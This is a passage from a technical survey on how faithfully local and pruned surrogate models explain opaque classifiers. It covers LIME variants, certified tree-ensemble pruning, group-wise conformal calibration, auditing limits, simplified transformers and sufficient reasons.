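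*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes local surrogates as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage (the size of the region the surrogate describes). In one toy example, a tree with seven leaves matched an opaque model on 92% of a grid that spanned the data. The paper argues that on a smaller region, a tree of the same size could do at least as well, or a simpler tree could do equally well.

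A surrogate is usually, though not always, more faithful over a smaller region. Shrinking a region never increases the minimum size of a surrogate that must agree with the model everywhere inside it, but it can lower average fidelity. Suppose a model refuses incomes below 30,000, approves those above 40,000, and alternates between approval and refusal every 1,000 in between, starting with approval. The best single threshold matches the model on 97.5% of incomes from 0 to 200,000. Between 30,000 and 40,000, no single threshold matches it on more than 60%, even if the surrogate can approve incomes below the threshold and refuse those above it.

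Poyiadzi and colleagues also trained a neural network on half-moon data and fitted linear surrogates around one input at a range of radii. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the widest neighbourhood but negative in narrower ones. The direction of the feature's effect, which is probably what most people want to learn from an explanation, therefore depended on the radius. To check that this wasn't an accident of sampling, they fitted 500 surrogates at every radius, each to a fresh sample of 200 points. The sign still changed, and fidelity generally fell as the radius grew.

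This is compatible with the lower fidelity that Laugel and colleagues found at small radii, because they kept one surrogate and changed only the sphere in which they measured it, while Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted a new surrogate to samples from each sphere. A surrogate can often approximate the model more easily in a small region, but only if it is fitted to samples from that region.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, used anchors to explain one prediction of a gradient-boosted tree ensemble on the Adult census data. An anchor is a rule that defines a box around the case, within which the opaque model nearly always makes the same decision. A lenient setting gave a rule that applied to 7,438 people, and the ensemble made the same prediction for 95% of them. A strict setting gave a rule that applied to 1,690 people, with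 98% agreement. The stricter rule had 35 exceptions instead of 389, but it covered less than a quarter as many people.

### A surrogate that can bend

A developer can allow a more complex surrogate instead of shrinking the region. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) replace LIME's linear surrogate with a sum of hinge functions, each of which is zero on one side of a chosen point and changes linearly on the other. Their method, HF-LIME, also draws its samples directly from the neighbourhood. An earlier method, LEMON, samples the same way but keeps the linear surrogate, so comparing the two shows the effect of the hinge functions.

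They tested the methods on five data sets with three kinds of opaque model. The error is the root mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the model's predicted probabilities on 50,000 synthetic inputs in the neighbourhood. For a random forest of 200 trees on credit data, the averages were:

| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.095 | 0.049 |
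| 1.0 | 0.169 | 0.150 | 0.074 |
| 2.9 (LIME's default) | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |

Across the experiments, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so better sampling accounts for most of the improvement. HF-LIME did not have the lowest error in every setting, although Shrestha and colleagues write that it did. Their results include exceptions, such as a neural network on breast cancer data at the default width, where LEMON's error was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287.

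An error of 0.09 can still turn a predicted probability of 0.55 into 0.46 and reverse the decision. It is also an average, so it puts no useful limit on the error for any one input. A low error in a tiny neighbourhood may mean only that the model's score hardly changes there, in which case a constant prediction would be almost as accurate.

Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, recommend a measure that accounts for this. It compares the surrogate's error with that of a flat line. Let $h_i$ be the opaque model's output on sample $i$, with weights $w_i$ that are larger near the case. Any set of predictions $q_i$ then has the weighted squared error $E(q)=\sum_i w_i(q_i-h_i)^2$. With $g$ for the surrogate and $\bar h$ for the weighted mean of the $h_i$, the measure is

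$$R^2_{\text{local}}=1-\frac{E(g)}{E(\bar h)}.$$

A surrogate that always predicts the mean gets a value of zero. For the applicant whose neighbours all have a score of one third, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined, so the developer can tell that the neighbourhood has no variation to explain.

Yao and colleagues also propose that developers report three things: how they defined the neighbourhood, the share of test cases on which the local fit was acceptable, and where local and global surrogates disagree. They call the second figure coverage, although it measures something different from the size of a region. It would show, for example, if a fifth of applicants had no usable explanation despite a good average fit. Disagreements are useful because two surrogates that give different decisions for the same input can't both match the opaque model, and running the model on that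 input shows which one is wrong. The proposal doesn't define an acceptable fit, so a developer could still choose a lenient standard.

### Why the fit is normally an estimate

LIME queries the opaque model only on a sample of inputs, so it can't prove that the surrogate agrees with the model on the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the generated samples and showing the result to the user. But LIME fitted the surrogate to these same samples, so the estimate may be too favourable.

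A neighbourhood with finitely many inputs is an exception. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) explains image classifiers by dividing a picture into segments and covering some of them. Ten segments give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations, few enough to run the opaque model on all of them. A tree with one leaf for each combination then reproduces the model's outputs exactly. On 100 images, such trees had zero error, while LIME's average weighted squared error for the top class was 0.034. However, such a tree may be no more than a table of the model's outputs, and each extra segment doubles the number of leaves. The guarantee also applies only to pictures made by covering those segments in the same way.

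Sokol and Flach note that the method fails for continuous tabular features. It would have to sort their values into bins, and a bin such as "income between 30,000 and 40,000" contains many inputs that the model may treat differently. But for a tree ensemble, someone who can see the split thresholds can use them as bin edges, so that each combination of bins is a single cell. If a box around an applicant contains two thresholds on each of eight features, it has $3^8=6{,}561$ cells. If a surrogate tree uses the same thresholds, a computer could compare it with the ensemble in every cell in under a second. For larger boxes, FIPE's oracle could search for a counterexample. Local surrogates usually lack a certificate because their designers wanted methods that work on any model, not because a small region is hard to check.

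### How many cases an audit needs

LIME queries the opaque model on new inputs, which an outsider may be unable to do. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers applicants in this position who don't trust a company and pool the decisions and explanations they have received. Each explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple classifier that should match the opaque model there. The applicants want to know what share of the explanations are bad, meaning that the classifier disagrees with the model on at least a fraction $\gamma$ of its region.

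To check one applicant's explanation, the group needs other applicants who fall inside the same region. If the region has probability $\lambda$, a pool of $n$ applicants contains about $n\lambda$ who fall inside it. With $\lambda=1/10{,}000$, the group needs a pool of about 500,000 to find 50 such applicants.

Combining weak evidence from many regions might seem to avoid this problem. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that it can't in general. For any auditing method there are a classifier and a set of explanations, with $\lambda$ as the probability of the smallest region, on which the method gives an inaccurate answer at least a third of the time if

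$$n\ \le\ \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the larger of two error tolerances and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small tolerances, the required number of cases therefore grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. They also give an auditing method whose requirement grows at the same rate, so the size of the regions really is the main obstacle.

With many features, the regions where an explanation is accurate can be extremely small. In one constructed example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the classifier gives the middle sphere one label and the other two the opposite label. A linear explanation covering a ball around a point on the outer sphere is either wrong on at least a sixth of the ball, or the ball has probability at most $3^{1-d}$. With $d=17$ features, that bound is about one in 43 million. The problem can be much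 milder on real tabular data, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect anchors on data with few features to be auditable.

Dasgupta and colleagues find a related limit when they count distinct explanations instead of measuring regions. They define *consistency* as the probability that two inputs with the same explanation get the same decision. *Sufficiency* is the probability that an input gets the same decision as the explained case if that case's explanation also applies to it, even if the input has a different explanation of its own. An auditor can estimate either one only from explanations that apply to at least two of the sampled cases. If there are $K$ distinct explanations, the mean squared error is at most $\varepsilon$ when

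$$n\ \ge\ K\cdot\frac{12}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{3}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, this is about 6,800 cases per explanation. Far fewer can be enough in practice. A test applied the estimator to a decision tree with 2,048 leaves and used each leaf's rule as the explanation, so both true values were 1. The estimate reached 0.9 after 4,300 cases, or about two per leaf.

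If every explanation is unique, no number of cases is enough to estimate consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues constructed two explainers that give identical explanations on any finite sample, although one has perfect consistency and the other has a consistency of 0.5. They also tested an explainer for film reviews that highlighted every word of each review. Its consistency was perfect by definition, because two reviews with the same words get the same prediction, but it was estimated at 0.0.

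An auditor who can run the opaque model on chosen inputs avoids much of this difficulty, because they can sample inside a rare region as quickly as inside a common one. If a thousand such inputs produced no mismatch, the auditor could bound the region's mismatch rate at about 0.3% for inputs drawn the same way. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that high-dimensional explanations need a third-party auditor with more access to the model.

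### Why good local surrogates may not add up

Suppose a bank offers a subsidised loan to people who earn between 20,000 and 40,000. A local surrogate near 20,000 correctly shows that a higher income helps, and another near 40,000 correctly shows that it hurts. Averaging their slopes gives zero and suggests that income doesn't matter, although income alone determines every decision. To combine the two surrogates, a reader needs to know where each one applies and how the model behaves between those regions.

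LIME often does not specify the region in which its linear surrogate is accurate. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that without this information, nobody can tell whether the surrogate applies to another person. Even when the regions are stated, two surrogates can contradict each other where their regions overlap if each matches the opaque model on only 95% of its region, but not if both match it exactly.

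Rules state their regions explicitly, but they can still conflict with the model's decisions. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes a customer who is refused a loan, then learns that someone else met the conditions given for the refusal and got one. To prevent this, its algorithm looks for rules that have no exceptions among past cases. One such rule applied to 700 people, 7.1% of the data, and the model treated them all alike. *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Rudin and Shaposhnik, 2023) develops this approach, which requires rules to agree with the model's predictions on the data instead of approximating the model near one case.

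This is still agreement on a sample, so the next applicant may be an exception. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) requires a rule to hold for every possible input that meets its conditions. In its tests, rules from Anchors and from an earlier method by Rudin and Shaposhnik often failed that requirement.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a more general reason why local explanations may reveal little about a model as a whole. They call an explanation *informative* if the models that match both a given prediction and its explanation form a less complex set than those that match the prediction alone. They measure a set's complexity by how well its members can fit random labels. If the opaque model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is not informative,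 because any candidate can be altered in a tiny area around that point to have the required gradient without changing its outputs on a sample elsewhere.

They prove similar results for anchors when the opaque model could be any decision tree. Anchors do become informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Gradients can also become informative if the developer attests that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood and not only at the point itself. An applicant who can't inspect the model would have to take the developer's word for that, unless someone with access has checked it.

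## What does agreement inside a region say about inputs outside it?

A proof that a surrogate agrees with the opaque model inside a region places no limit on disagreement outside it. The surrogate could contradict the model on every input outside the region and the proof would still hold, because it covers only inputs inside. If the region contains 90% of future inputs, overall agreement can be anywhere from 90% to 100%.

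Real surrogates usually do much better than the worst case. PINE's surrogates agreed with the original model on about 99% of test inputs even when the proof covered only a fifth of those inputs, probably because PINE also fits its surrogates to examples outside the region. But that figure is an average over data similar to the training data. A surrogate can still be wrong about a particular group of people, and the average may not hold for future inputs.

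### Who the missing tenth can be

Suppose a bank's model approves applicants who earn more than 40,000, but requires an income of 60,000 for people who moved to the country within the past year. These recent arrivals make up a tenth of applicants. A plausibility score based on probability, like PINE's, tends to rate them as unusual because they are a minority. If the score treats "recent arrival" as independent of the other features, a "yes" adds $-\ln 0.1\approx2.3$ and a "no" adds $-\ln 0.9\approx0.1$.

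Now suppose that every recent arrival scores higher than every other applicant. The developer sets $\alpha=0.1$ and calibrates on 999 applicants, 99 of them recent arrivals. The threshold is the 900th lowest score, which belongs to the most unusual of the 900 other applicants. The region covers about 90% of future applicants, as intended, but no recent arrivals. The threshold would vary slightly with the calibration sample, but if no scores tie, the region covers only about 4% of recent arrivals on average across samples.

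A surrogate that approves everyone above 40,000 is faithful on this region. An auditor who reads it would conclude that the bank treats recent arrivals like everyone else. PINE would reject this surrogate if its fit set included a recent arrival earning between 40,000 and 60,000, but PACE could accept it because it doesn't use training examples outside its region.

A group's size limits how badly the region can neglect it. If a region misses a share $\alpha$ of the population, and a group makes up a share $q$, then the region covers at least

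$$1-\frac{\alpha}{q}$$

of the group. For a group of 10%, $\alpha=0.05$ guarantees only 50% coverage, and the developer would need $\alpha=0.01$ to guarantee 90%. At $\alpha=0.8$, the region could leave out any group that makes up less than four fifths of the population.

Such differences can be large in hospital data. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) predicted whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They used standard conformal prediction to give each patient a set of possible outcomes, aiming to include the true outcome for 90% of patients. With boosted trees on one data set, the sets included the true outcome for only 16.1% of the patients who died, but still for 89.5% of patients overall because deaths were rare.

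### A separate threshold for each group

The standard repair is to calibrate each group separately, which statisticians call Mondrian calibration. For PINE, the developer would sort the calibration scores by group and compute a threshold $\tau_g$ for each group $g$. If calibration and future inputs are exchangeable within each group, the region then covers at least $1-\alpha$ of every group on average over calibration samples. The oracle needs only a small change. Let $q_g(x)$ be 1 if $x$ belongs to group $g$ and 0 otherwise. The solver's condition becomes

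$$s(x)\ \le\ \sum_g \tau_g\,q_g(x),$$

which is still linear when group membership is one of the model's input features.

Developers could also group inputs by the opaque model's decision. PINE's oracle already searches the inputs of each class separately, so separate thresholds for refusals and approvals would add no variables. With $\alpha=0.1$, the region would then have to include about 90% of refused applicants, so it could not contain only approvals.

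For $\alpha=0.1$, a group with fewer than nine calibration inputs gets an infinite threshold, so the surrogate has to match the opaque model on every possible member of that group, which is safe but may take many trees. Slightly larger groups get a finite but imprecise threshold. *Calibrated Counterfactual Conformal Fairness (C3F)* (2025) gives a lower bound on coverage that holds for all groups at once with a chosen probability. With two groups, a 95% probability and no change in the population, the bound is 15 percentage points below the target for a group with 100 calibration inputs, and 1.5 points below for a group with 10,000.

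Someone also has to choose the groups in advance. A study by You and colleagues grouped patients by whether the hospital had recorded a particular measurement. In all six combinations of data set and model, this brought coverage in the group with worse coverage closer to the target, by a median of 1.9 percentage points. But grouping patients by predicted risk worked better when they checked a much wider range of groups. Overlapping groups, such as women and people under 25, need more elaborate methods. In simulations with four overlapping groups, *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) found that two such methods achieved accurate coverage in each group, while ordinary split conformal calibration did worse.

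### When the population changes

If the mix of loan applicants changes, the proof of agreement still holds, because it covers every input in the region, however often each occurs. But the guaranteed rate of agreement across all applicants changes with the share who fall inside the region. If the bank opens branches in areas with many newcomers and recent arrivals go from 10% to 30% of applicants, a region that includes everyone except recent arrivals now covers 70% of applicants instead of 90%.

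For such shifts, Yajima and Matsui recommend both recalibration and monitoring. Monitoring is easy for PINE because its plausibility score depends only on the input, so the bank can count how many new applicants fall inside the region without waiting to see who repays. If 900 of 1,000 applicants drawn at random from the new population fall inside it, the bank can be 95% confident that the region covers at least about 88% of that population.

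Recalibration takes more work. The developer recomputes the threshold from the new applicants' scores. If the threshold falls, the region shrinks and the old proof still covers it. If it rises, the region grows, so the oracle has to search the added part and the surrogate may need more trees. Recent arrivals make up 30% of applicants, so a region that covers 90% of all applicants has to include about two thirds of these arrivals. The surrogate can probably no longer ignore the bank's stricter rule.

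Much of the research on recalibration addresses a harder problem. Ordinary conformal scores depend on the true outcome, which nobody knows yet for a new population. A common remedy is to reweight the old calibration examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the new inputs. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, explain why this fails when the two populations barely overlap. A few examples receive most of the weight, and the effective sample size,

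$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

collapses. If recent arrivals go from 1% to 30% of applicants, 10 of 1,000 old examples get a weight of 30 each and the other 990 get about 0.7. The thousand examples are then worth about 105.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues cap the weights, and a selective version of their method also sets aside new inputs that the old data don't support. On data sets of molecular properties, they reduced the error in coverage by more than half compared with existing methods. The selective version's guarantee applies only to the inputs it keeps. A developer using PINE needs the weights only if new inputs are scarce, because otherwise the new inputs can serve as the calibration set.

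Separate thresholds for groups don't solve the problem of shift, because members of the same group can differ from place to place. When You and colleagues evaluated each hospital separately, the benefit of their grouping shrank for all three kinds of model, and for boosted trees it reversed, though by too little to rule out chance. Part of the benefit in the pooled data had come from too little coverage at one hospital cancelling out too much at another. A bank that monitors its region should therefore count separately for each branch. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) adds that methods designed to equalise coverage in a stable population may lose even their average guarantee when the inputs shift, and proposes a reweighted version for that case.

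### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

The clearest experiment on what happens outside familiar data is in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformer language models, simplified them using methods common in research on such models, and compared each original with its simplified version on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

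A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of symbols. At each position, its attention heads determine which earlier symbols matter by comparing a list of numbers for the current position, the query, with a similar list for each earlier position, the key. Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

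The original models were perfectly accurate on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training with different bracket types, nearly perfect on sequences with new patterns, and about 75% accurate on sequences with deeper nesting than in training.

Two of the simplifications used data. One projected the second layer's 32-dimensional keys and queries onto the few directions that best captured their variation over 1,000 training sequences. The other sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. With only four dimensions, the projected model made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of familiar patterns. On new patterns it deviated considerably from the original, which still handled them almost perfectly. Clustering had the same weakness. Relying on these simplified models would have led someone to underestimate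 what the originals could do.

This seems to be because the strongest directions capture coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lose finer distinctions between depths. The coarse information was enough for the familiar test, but even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

The third simplification, which used no data, made the head put all its attention on the best-matching position instead of spreading it over several. This model matched the original closely on familiar and new patterns, but that agreement did not extend to another kind of unfamiliar input, deeper nesting, where the simplified model was slightly more accurate. For an auditor this is also an error, because the simplified model would make the original look more reliable than it is.

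Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection experiment on larger transformers that predict the next character of computer code, trained on Java and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on the other languages, but deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference. The gap was largest where a prediction required precise copying. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

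These results show that near-perfect agreement on familiar inputs can fail on inputs that the original model handles well, and that the error can go in either direction. But the models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time. They expect that also fitting the simplification to unfamiliar data would close some of the gaps. They didn't prove agreement on any region, so the results don't show how a certified tree surrogate would behave.

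### Newer stand-ins for language models

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, showed that models can agree on familiar data while following different rules. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject bracket sequences. In the training data, every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also correctly nested, so a model could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on such data, so any two of them agreed on at least 98% of it. On sequences with equal counts but incorrect nesting, one cluster of models accepted nearly everything and another mostly rejected them. A few classified them by the first symbol alone. A surrogate fitted only to the familiar decisions could likewise have learned any of these rules.

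Li and colleagues could often use a model's attention patterns on familiar data to predict which rule it would follow on other inputs. Internal evidence can therefore narrow down what a model will do on those inputs, even when its decisions on the familiar data can't.

Researchers now also build stand-ins for much larger language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of an 18-layer model at Anthropic with more interpretable components. The replacement predicted the same next token (a word or part of one) as the original half of the time on a diverse set of prompts that excluded those where the original was very confident. To study one prompt, they add a correction that makes the replacement's outputs match the original's exactly. The match holds only on that input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes about the same technique,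 so the guarantee region is a single prompt.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a smaller model and its replacement, measured on 50 prompts for each stage of the task. The 50% result also involved a different model and replacement method, so the choice of prompts can't explain the whole gap. Both percentages are hard to interpret without a description of the prompts used to measure them.

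Other researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces its behaviour on some task while they hold the rest at fixed values. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found seven pairs of task variants where the circuit for each variant failed on the other. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same method. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher value on one common agreement score did worse on held-out data.

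*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) required proof that a circuit's scores stay close to those of the full network, a small vision model, throughout a small neighbourhood around each chosen image. Of the circuits that had passed a check on sampled inputs, only 46.5% met this requirement on one data set and 9.5% on another, so agreement could fail very close to the inputs that researchers had checked. Circuits built with a solver all met it and were only slightly larger, with 19.2 components instead of 16.5 on the first data set. But each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second, and the proof does not cover inputs outside the neighbourhoods.

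*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports more encouraging results for image classifiers. Its method found circuits on the original images and again on shifted ones, and the two sets usually overlapped more than they did with uncertified methods. Certification may therefore favour structure that also holds on other inputs, though it doesn't guarantee this.

### Rare people and impossible ones

Auditors have good reason to want a surrogate to cover unusual inputs. Training data contain few examples of unusual people, so a model's decisions about them are more likely to be poor, and an average over the test data would hardly show it. But a surrogate that is faithful over the whole input space also uses trees to match the model on impossible inputs. No threshold on a plausibility score is certain to separate impossible inputs from rare people, because both can have a low probability.

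A developer can instead exclude contradictions by rule. In the example with two features from COMPAS, $a$ means "no prior offences" and $b$ means "more than three". The rule

$$a+b\le1$$

removes the impossible defendant and nobody else, which was enough to reduce the smallest surrogate from three learners to one. For the Adult records, similar rules would forbid "never married" together with "wife", or preschool as the highest level of education together with many years of schooling. Each is a single linear inequality in variables that the oracle already has.

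A region defined by rules needs no calibration, and a change in the population doesn't weaken it. If every real input obeys the rules, the guarantee covers all of them, however rare. Rules can also improve a statistical region $R$. If $L$ is the set of inputs that obey the rules, then $R\cap L$ covers exactly as many real people as $R$, and its smallest surrogate is never larger than the smallest one for $R$.

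How many trees this would save on real data is uncertain. Rules exclude only the combinations someone has written down, and combinations that are absurd but not contradictory remain in the region. The Adult dataset, where PINE saved no trees at $\alpha=0.05$, would be a good test because pruning with rules alone would show how many trees the contradictory records require.

Data can also violate a rule that holds in the real world. A clerk may tick two mutually exclusive boxes, and the opaque model will still output a decision for that record. The guarantee is complete only if the bank's software rejects such records before they reach the model.

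### Sending outside inputs back to the opaque model

If a region has to leave out real people, the developer can at least make its boundary visible. Yajima and Matsui point out that checking whether a new input belongs to PINE's region takes only a comparison of its score with the threshold. A combined system could use this test to choose between the two models:

$$F(x)=\begin{cases}G(x) & \text{if } s(x)\le\tau(\alpha),\\ H(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

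The combined system $F$ makes the same decision as the opaque model on every input, whatever the surrogate does outside the region. It saves computation only if most inputs fall inside the region. PINE reduced ensembles of 30 trees to an average of 16.6 at $\alpha=0.05$, so $F$ would use about 17.3 trees per decision. At $\alpha=0.8$, the surrogate has 9.7 trees, but four fifths of inputs may need the original ensemble, which raises the average to 25.9. Pruning over the whole input space needed only 19.5 trees for every input. $F$ saves no memory, because it keeps all the original trees.

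The fallback gives the correct decision but doesn't explain it more simply. A recent arrival outside the region would learn that the surrogate may not apply, which is better than reading a false rule. But if the region excludes all recent arrivals, they all get this answer, and the bank's stricter income requirement remains hidden. The test helps readers who have only the surrogate if the developer also publishes the score's probability tables and threshold. With PACE, they would also need the opaque model's confidence margin.

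With tree ensembles, a developer can also search outside the region directly. After pruning, the solver could look for the input with the lowest plausibility score on which the two models disagree. If it finishes, it has proved that both models make the same decision on every input with a lower score, which shows how far the agreement extends beyond the original threshold. If it finishes without finding a disagreement, the surrogate is faithful on the whole space that the rules allow. For the surrogate that approves everyone above 40,000, the solver would return a recent arrival who earns between 40,000 and 60,000, and the auditor would discover the bank's second rule.

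## Does a surrogate with identical decisions also give the model's reasons?

Even when a proof covers an applicant, it shows only that the surrogate and the opaque model both refuse the loan. The applicant also wants to know why, and the two models might refuse for different reasons. Rudin (2018) raises this problem in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, along with the more basic problem that no explanation can be completely faithful to an opaque model.

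### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched everything the original model computes would equal that model and make the original unnecessary. Any other explanation must misdescribe the model on some inputs. If it is wrong about 10% of decisions, someone who can't tell which ones has little reason to trust the explanation or the model.

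But a large model and a small one can compute the same decision function. In the loan example, the middle tree alone makes every decision that the three-tree vote makes. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer call such a tree "a new representation of the same classifier". FIPE reduced 1,000 trees on the FICO data to 18 without changing any decision. Everything these surrogates imply about the original's decisions is true, so Rudin's claim is too strong for tree ensembles.

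The rest of Rudin's argument is stronger. She adds that if a completely faithful explanation existed, the original model would have been interpretable all along. A small surrogate with identical decisions makes the original unnecessary, unless someone needs its scores. It also shows that a small model can be as accurate as the large one, which supports her main recommendation to use interpretable models from the start. She argues that complex models often have no significant advantage on structured data with meaningful features. Her example is a set of three rules about age and past crimes that is as accurate as the commercial risk score COMPAS. The household income survey is a less clear case, because a single readable tree did much worse than the ensemble, although ten rules came close.

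Her objection also still applies in practice to ensembles that hardly shrink. When FIPE has to keep 97 of 100 trees, the developer can offer either a surrogate that is too large to read or one that disagrees with the model on some inputs. With a regional guarantee, the reader at least knows where the surrogate is certain to match the model.

### Different trees, same decisions

Rudin argues that an explanation can perform almost identically to the original model while using completely different features. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because those features are correlated with race, a fairly accurate explanation could still be that the model predicts someone's arrest because they are black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on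 race and concluded that COMPAS did too. She suggests calling these simplified models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

The trees and weights of a pruned ensemble are open to the same criticism. In the earlier example of five equal trees, any three reproduce every decision, so there are ten smallest surrogates, and each tree appears in six of them. The trees the solver returns are therefore not evidence of which ones mattered most in the original. PACE's surrogates may contain none of the original trees, as Akkerman and colleagues found on several data sets.

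A surrogate that is faithful on the whole input space has less freedom in which features it tests than in which trees it uses. If changing feature $j$ alone can change the original's decision, there are two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in feature $j$, with $H(x)\ne H(x')$. A surrogate that never tests feature $j$ makes the same decision on both, so it disagrees with the original on one of them. A faithful surrogate must therefore test every feature that can affect the original's decision, though it may also test others.

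On a smaller region, this argument works only if the region contains both $x$ and $x'$. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) gives a simple exception. If two features always have the same value, a model that uses only the first and a model that uses only the second can agree on every possible input.

A badly chosen region can produce the same effect when the features are only correlated. Suppose a model rates everyone with more than three prior offences "high risk", and in the chosen region all of those people live in the north of a city and everyone else lives in the south. A surrogate that tests only the address is faithful there. Pruning could return this surrogate only if one of the original trees tests the address, but PACE might grow such a tree itself.

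A surrogate that makes identical decisions may show which facts about a person were enough for the decision, which is what researchers in logic-based explanation mean by a reason. It doesn't show how the original model reached that decision.

### Sufficient reasons

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define a sufficient reason as a minimal set of an input's feature values that fixes the decision, whatever the other values are. Other researchers call it an abductive explanation. In one of their examples, a college admits applicants who have passed the entrance exam and also have a high grade average, have work experience or have applied before. Greg has passed the exam, applied before and worked, but his grades are not high. His admission has two sufficient reasons:

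- He passed the exam and has applied before.
- He passed the exam and has work experience.

Passing the exam is in both, so it is a necessary characteristic. Darwiche and Hirth prove that changing one necessary characteristic, and nothing else, always changes the decision.

To state the definition for a region $R$, let $x$ be an input in $R$, let $S$ be a set of features and write $x_S$ for the values that $x$ has on them. The set $S$ is sufficient for the decision $H(x)$ on $R$ if

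$$H(y)=H(x)\quad\text{for every } y\in R \text{ with } y_S=x_S.$$

A sufficient set of features is a sufficient reason on $R$ if no proper subset of it is sufficient. At least one sufficient reason always exists. The set of all features is sufficient, because only $x$ itself matches $x$ on every feature, and we can drop features one at a time until dropping any other would make the set insufficient.

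Suppose a surrogate $G$ is faithful on $R$. The definition compares decisions only at $x$ and at inputs $y$ in $R$, and $G$ and $H$ agree on all of these inputs. The condition therefore holds for $G$ exactly when it holds for $H$, so both models have the same sufficient reasons on $R$. If $R$ is the whole input space, two models with identical decisions have the same sufficient reasons for every decision, however different their trees and weights are.

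If a surrogate makes the same decision as the opaque model on every input, reasons can be computed from whichever model is smaller or more convenient. Darwiche and Hirth do this by converting a Bayesian network, a probabilistic model, into a decision diagram that makes identical decisions. With a pruned ensemble, a solver has fewer trees to track when it fixes the values in $S$ and searches for an input with a different decision. If it proves that none exists, $S$ is sufficient for the opaque model too.

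If the surrogate is faithful only on a region, the search for reasons has to stay inside that region. Otherwise it also compares decisions on inputs where the two models may differ, and the reasons can then differ too. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, apply the same principle when some combinations of features are impossible. They require that, under any good definition of a reason, the reasons not depend on what the model would decide for those combinations.

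### Reasons for the three-learner ensemble

The ensemble of three learners that rates defendants as low or high risk shows the difference between matching a model's decisions and giving its reasons. Here $a=1$ means no prior offences and $b=1$ means more than three. The ensemble decides "low risk" when $a=1$ or $b=0$, while the surrogate $h_1$ does so only when $b=0$. They disagree only when $a=b=1$, a combination no defendant can have.

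A defendant with more than three prior offences has $a=0$ and $b=1$, and both models rate this defendant "high risk". Over all four cells, $b=1$ is a sufficient reason for $h_1$'s decision but not for the ensemble's, because the ensemble rates the impossible defendant with $a=1$ and $b=1$ as low risk. The ensemble's only sufficient reason is $a=0$ together with $b=1$. When the search leaves out the impossible cell, $b=1$ is sufficient for both models.

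| Prior offences | Decision | Ensemble, all four cells | $h_1$, all four cells | Both models, impossible cell excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | low | $a=1$, or $b=0$ | $b=0$ | $a=1$, or $b=0$ |
| One to three | low | $b=0$ | $b=0$ | $b=0$ |
| More than three | high | $a=0$ with $b=1$ | $b=1$ | $b=1$ |

The ensemble's longer reason is that the defendant has some prior offences and has more than three. The first condition is redundant for any real person.

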